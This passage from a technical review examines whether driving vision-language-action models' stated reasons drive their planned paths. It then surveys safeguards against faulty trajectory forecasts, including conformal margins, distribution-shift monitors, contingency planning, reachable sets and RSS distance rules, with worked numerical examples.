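Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether one model's path depends on its own words. This objection does not apply to the last row of the table, because Song and colleagues changed the words of a single trained model. But that row gives only the plan's quality score, which can stay the same when the plan changes.

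Manalu and colleagues measured the change directly in four published models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. They edited each model's stated reason, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to proceeding because the road is clear, and generated the path again. A model may also react to a mere change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

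$$\Delta=d(\text{edited reason})-d(\text{paraphrase})$$

where d is the distance from the original path. If the edit moves the path by 0.5 metres and the paraphrase by 0.3, only 0.2 metres are due to the meaning. Across the models, changes in meaning had small effects compared with blanking the cameras. The researchers conclude that reasons and actions are only weakly coupled.

Blanking every camera is a drastic intervention, so even a small fraction of its effect could be noticeable. Ignoring a false reason can also be good driving. If the stated reason is that the road is clear but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should brake. The result is therefore evidence against the text as an explanation, but the plan may still be sound.

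In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to erase the object cited in a model's stated reason, then ran the model again. They left the car's past motion unchanged, so if the car had already started braking for a pedestrian, the input still contained that braking after the pedestrian was erased. A model that kept slowing down while its stated reason changed might therefore be relying on the car's past motion, the shortcut that Li and colleagues found.

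Training for accuracy does not seem to make a model's stated reasons match its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found that the models with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give reasons that did not fit their actions. Another AI model judged one of them fully consistent in only 49% of cases on US driving videos. Training for consistency helped but raised the path error by about 5%.

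A model that answers questions about causes correctly may still plan poorly. *CausalDriveBench* tested 13 models on which road users mattered and what would change if, for example, a light turned red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across models, these scores had no statistically detectable relation to the accuracy of the planned paths, though with so few models only a strong relation would have been detectable. When a question changed the scene, most models' paths either changed too much or stayed almost the same.

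A stated reason can be true and still leave out a spurious cue. In the parked-car example, a model might write that it is turning right to follow its route without mentioning that the parked cars made it start the turn early. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with its paths in simulated driving, but a reason and a path can agree even when both depend on the same irrelevant cars. To find such a cue, researchers would have to erase road users that the model did not mention and check whether the plan changes.

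## Safeguards when a prediction is wrong

A driving system can limit the harm of a wrong forecast even if nobody knows which cue misled the predictor. The planner can keep more distance from predicted paths, plan for several outcomes, or stay within limits that do not depend on the forecast. A separate monitor can check for signs that the forecasts have become unreliable.

### Error margins with a guarantee

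A predictor's uncertainty is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, if it gives each car a region with a 90% chance of containing the car's future position, about 90% of the cars should end up inside their regions. In tests with pedestrian recordings, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that planners succeeded more often when the predictor was better calibrated, although their routes became somewhat longer and slower.

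A well-calibrated model can still rely on a spurious cue. The model in the parked-car example is perfectly calibrated on its training street, but not after the parking ban.

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to set a margin around its forecasts, and it works with any predictor. An engineer sets aside K recorded scenes that the predictor did not train on and measures the error R in each, such as the distance between the predicted and true endpoints. For an allowed miss rate δ, the margin q is the error at position ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉ when the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. The guarantee for a new scene is

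$$P(R_{\text{new}}\le q)\ge 1-\delta$$

With 1,000 calibration scenes and a miss rate of 10%, q is the 901st smallest error. If the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than q is therefore 901 in 1,001, or just over 90%.

Conformal calibration assumes that the new scene and the calibration scenes could be shuffled together without making a statistical difference. The method works well when this assumption holds. On highway recordings, *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports coverage close to its 95% target after calibration.

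Long, Zhao and colleagues tested the guarantee on 49,787 nuScenes tracks in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026). Their predictor extrapolated each track at constant speed and heading, so the 90% margin at six seconds was very wide, at 24 metres. Over 1,000 random choices of calibration scenes, the margin covered 90.1% of the other tracks on average. But an engineer would calibrate only once, and only 55% of the choices reached 90% coverage, because some happened to include too many easy scenes. With 1,000 calibration scenes, the shortfall is usually only about a percentage point. Correcting for this risk widened the margin to between 24.8 and 26.8 metres.

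### Margins after a distribution shift

A change in the traffic is the larger problem. When Long and colleagues calibrated the margin on cars driving straight, it covered only 66.9% of turning cars instead of 90%. Including turns in the calibration data does not fully solve this, because the guarantee holds only on average over all scenes. If 87% of cars go straight and 13% turn, a margin that covers 95% of the cars going straight and 57% of the turning cars still covers 90% overall.

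A margin of several metres around the forecast would cover most of the changes in the deletion test, but not a turn that the model failed to predict. If the model forecasts straight travel, a circle wide enough to include a right turn would also cover the neighbouring lanes and leave the planner almost no free space.

Engineers can widen the margin in advance if they know how large the shift might be. Let ρ be the largest share of scenes that could differ between calibration and use. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes a correction that raises the target coverage from 1−δ to 1−δ+ρ, provided ρ is smaller than δ. For 90% coverage and a shift of up to 5%, the margin has to cover 95% of the calibration errors. If the shift could reach 10%, this method gives no useful margin for 90% coverage.

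Long and colleagues used corrections of this general kind to restore average coverage of turning cars to at least 90%, but the margin grew from 20 metres to between 30 and 37 metres. They had to specify the size of the shift, and they describe estimating it from data as an open problem. Nobody would have an estimate of the shift for a parking ban that the operator did not know about.

In one experiment, calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference. That result may not carry over to learned predictors, because the experiment used constant-speed extrapolation, which ignores the map and other traffic and so cannot learn local cues. The learned predictor in the *UniTraj* city tests did much worse after the same move.

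The safeguard can also cause a distribution shift. A car with wide margins leaves larger gaps, and other drivers may cut into them more often than they did in the calibration recordings. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) proposes calibrating, driving with the new margins, and recalibrating on the resulting traffic until the margins stop changing.

### Monitors for unfamiliar scenes

A monitor could warn the planner that the forecasts, and any margins based on them, no longer deserve trust. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, track the prediction errors that become visible as other cars reveal their true paths. Errors naturally alternate between low values on quiet roads and high values in busy traffic, so a single large error is not a reliable warning. The monitor therefore collects errors in blocks of 50 and measures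 how far the pattern of consecutive errors in block k differs from the usual pattern. With D for this difference and ζ for an allowance for normal variation, it updates a running total:

$$W_k=\max\bigl(0,\;W_{k-1}+D_k-\zeta\bigr)$$

The total stays near zero in ordinary traffic and rises if the errors keep following an unusual pattern. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

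The table shows the share of ordinary samples that the monitor wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of shifted ones.

| Recordings | Monitor of Guo and Su | Best earlier method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Highway (NGSIM) | 24% | 36% |
| Mixed urban (nuScenes) | 31% | 43% |
| Dense urban (ApolloScape) | 39% | 51% |

These rates are too high for a monitor that makes the car stop. Suppose 1% of samples in mixed urban traffic are unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 samples, the monitor would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 3,069, or about 32 false alarms for every correct one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more unfamiliar samples.

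The test shifts were also artificial. Guo and Su altered recorded tracks by up to 1 metre, using the worst-case method of Zhang and colleagues, which raised the average prediction error by about 150%. The test favours the monitor because the method chooses alterations that increase error, which is what the monitor measures. It provides little evidence of how the monitor performs on the rare, large errors that can occur when parked cars are missing.

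In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) tested their earlier monitor on similar shifts. It took an average of 8.2 time steps to raise an alarm when given the type of shift in advance, and 12.4 when not. At two samples per second, as in nuScenes, 12.4 steps would be 6.2 seconds, during which a car at 54 km/h travels 93 metres. At ten samples per second, it would travel 19 metres.

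The paper gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.035, which by its definition means one false alarm every 29 steps. For another experiment, it reports more than 2,000 steps between false alarms, so the practical rate is unclear.

Any monitor of this type reacts only after errors occur, so it could help when a car enters a district where forecasts are consistently poor, but it cannot prevent the first missed turn. Its best use may be to trigger mild precautions, such as a lower speed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also describes a system that hands control to a simpler safety controller when a short look ahead shows that the vehicle could reach an unsafe state.

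### Planning for more than one outcome

Contingency planning prepares a separate plan for each predicted outcome but requires all the plans to begin with the same action, because the car cannot yet tell which outcome will happen. *ScePT* (2022) expresses this for M outcomes with probabilities $\pi_i$. With $a^i$ for the actions in plan i and J for the cost of a plan, such as delay and harsh braking, the planner solves

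$$\min_{a^1,\dots,a^M}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,J(a^i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad a^1_0=\dots=a^M_0\ \text{ and no collision in any outcome}$$

Other versions keep the plans identical for longer. In *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024), the plans share the same controls until a branching time, when it is expected to be clear which outcome is happening.

In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Another car is crossing its lane 45 metres ahead. The predictor gives a 95% probability that this car will clear the lane and a 5% probability that it will stop in it. The self-driving car needs two seconds to detect which happens and react. One planner uses only the most likely prediction and keeps the car at the same speed. Another slows the car gently, at 1 metre per second squared, so that it can still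 stop in time if the crossing car blocks the lane.

| | Follows the likeliest path | Keeps a braking option |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled in two seconds | 30 m | 28 m |
| Speed after two seconds | 15 m/s | 13 m/s |
| Distance left | 15 m | 17 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 18.8 m | 14.1 m |
| If the other car stops | Hits it at 24 km/h | Stops 2.9 m short |
| If the other car clears the lane | No delay | About 0.3 s of delay |

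The first planner crashes in one of every twenty such encounters. The second avoids all of these crashes, with a delay of about a quarter of a second.

Whether the plan is safe depends on the branching time, which is when the planner expects to know the outcome. At a constant 15 metres per second, the car has to start braking within 1.75 seconds to avoid a crash. If the planner expects to know the outcome after 1.5 seconds, keeping its speed looks safe, but the car will crash if the outcome only becomes clear after two seconds. *RACP* (2024) warns that a wrong branching time can commit a car to an overconfident plan. Its planner repeatedly updates the probabilities and plans again, so it does not need an exact estimate of the branching time.

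The condition that rules out collisions does not contain $\pi_i$, so the car would keep the option to brake even if the predictor put the chance of a stop at 0.5% instead of 5%. This would protect against overconfident forecasts like the one Zoox reported, as long as the planner does not discard unlikely outcomes to save time. But if the forecast leaves out an outcome, as predictors sometimes do with turns at intersections, the car will have no plan for it.

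Planners cannot prepare for every combination of outcomes in dense traffic. *ScePT* handled three joint outcomes, taking less than 60 milliseconds for planning and 240 for prediction on an ordinary processor. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) uses reachability analysis, which calculates where vehicles could physically go, to select the outcomes that need a plan.

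### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every position a road user could occupy at a given time, including positions to which a predictor assigns a low probability. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can accelerate or brake at 4 metres per second squared, the set is 4 metres long after one second and 36 metres long after three.

The planner looks for a path that stays out of these sets and ends in a safe state. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the car always has a previously checked fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. At each step it looks for a better path that leaves another fail-safe manoeuvre available. If it finds none, it carries out the one it has. The paper notes that longer horizons enlarge the sets and make the car too cautious. The calculation also has to be fast, and *Online monitoring for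 safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) gives a limit of 10 to 100 milliseconds. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) points out that quick calculations overestimate the sets, so they can find a danger that does not exist.

An invented example shows how much a self-driving car might have to slow down to guard against an unlikely movement. Another car is waiting in a side street, 2 metres from the self-driving car's lane. If it accelerated at 3 metres per second squared, it would enter the lane in 1.15 seconds. At 54 km/h, with a half-second delay, the self-driving car needs 26 metres to stop, but it can pass in time only if it is within 17 metres. Between 17 and 26 metres away, it can neither stop nor pass in time. To avoid ever being in that position, it would have to slow to about 28 km/h at every such side street, even though almost all waiting drivers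 stay where they are. Allowing for the cars' lengths would lower the required speed further.

Engineers can shrink the sets by removing manoeuvres that break traffic rules. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) first calculates everywhere other cars could go, then removes the parts that would break the rules. *SanDRA* (2025) also uses sets of legally feasible behaviour, in this case to check a language model's decisions, and computes fail-safe plans in parallel. Removing illegal manoeuvres improves traffic flow, but leaves the self-driving car unprotected against drivers who make them. For example, if drivers waiting in a side street have to yield, the car can pass at full speed, but it could crash if one of them pulls out. The same step could have excluded the manoeuvre in the Cruise crash, where a car went straight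 from a right-turn lane.

### Minimum-distance rules

Researchers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, developed a set of distance rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *Vision Zero* (2019) describes RSS as a "safety seal" on a self-driving car's decisions. For a car following another, the standard minimum distance is

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

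or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate before responding. It then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. If the gap becomes too short, the rear car has to brake.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and $a = 2$, $b_r = 4$ and $b_f = 8$ metres per second squared. The minimum distance is then about 26 metres. If a driver merges 15 metres ahead at the same speed, the self-driving car has to brake, even if the merging driver does not intend to slow down.

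The formula contains no forecast, so a spurious cue cannot affect it. But the proof of safety requires other road users to follow the rules too, as *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) argues that no car can ensure absolute safety through its own behaviour alone.

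The designers of RSS worried about blocked traffic from the start. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) quotes their warning that overly defensive driving would confuse other drivers, and lists a rule that a car should not wait forever for a perfect gap. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the rules can reduce comfort and progress, and that letting the car swerve as well as brake makes them less restrictive.

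Simulations suggest that fixed rules can improve a learned planner considerably. *Dash2Sim* (2026) recreated unusual scenes from dashcam videos and gave several planners the positions of other road users. A rule-based planner scored 20 to 35 points higher than every purely learned one. A hybrid that added a rule-based safety mechanism to Pluto, a learned planner, scored highest. Pluto alone scored at least 20 points below the rule-based planner, so the mechanism must have raised its score by more than 20 points.

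### What operators have described

In the recall filings discussed earlier, robotaxi operators describe emergency braking, such as Cruise's reflexive planner, and temporary driving limits, such as Zoox's restriction to slower roads. The operators do not mention conformal margins, scene monitors or reachable sets in these filings.

Driving limits are crude, but they work even when no one knows why a forecast failed. Emergency braking can leave a car in a dangerous place, as it did in the Cruise crash. A fail-safe manoeuvre has to end somewhere safe, and choosing that place can require forecasting where other cars will go.
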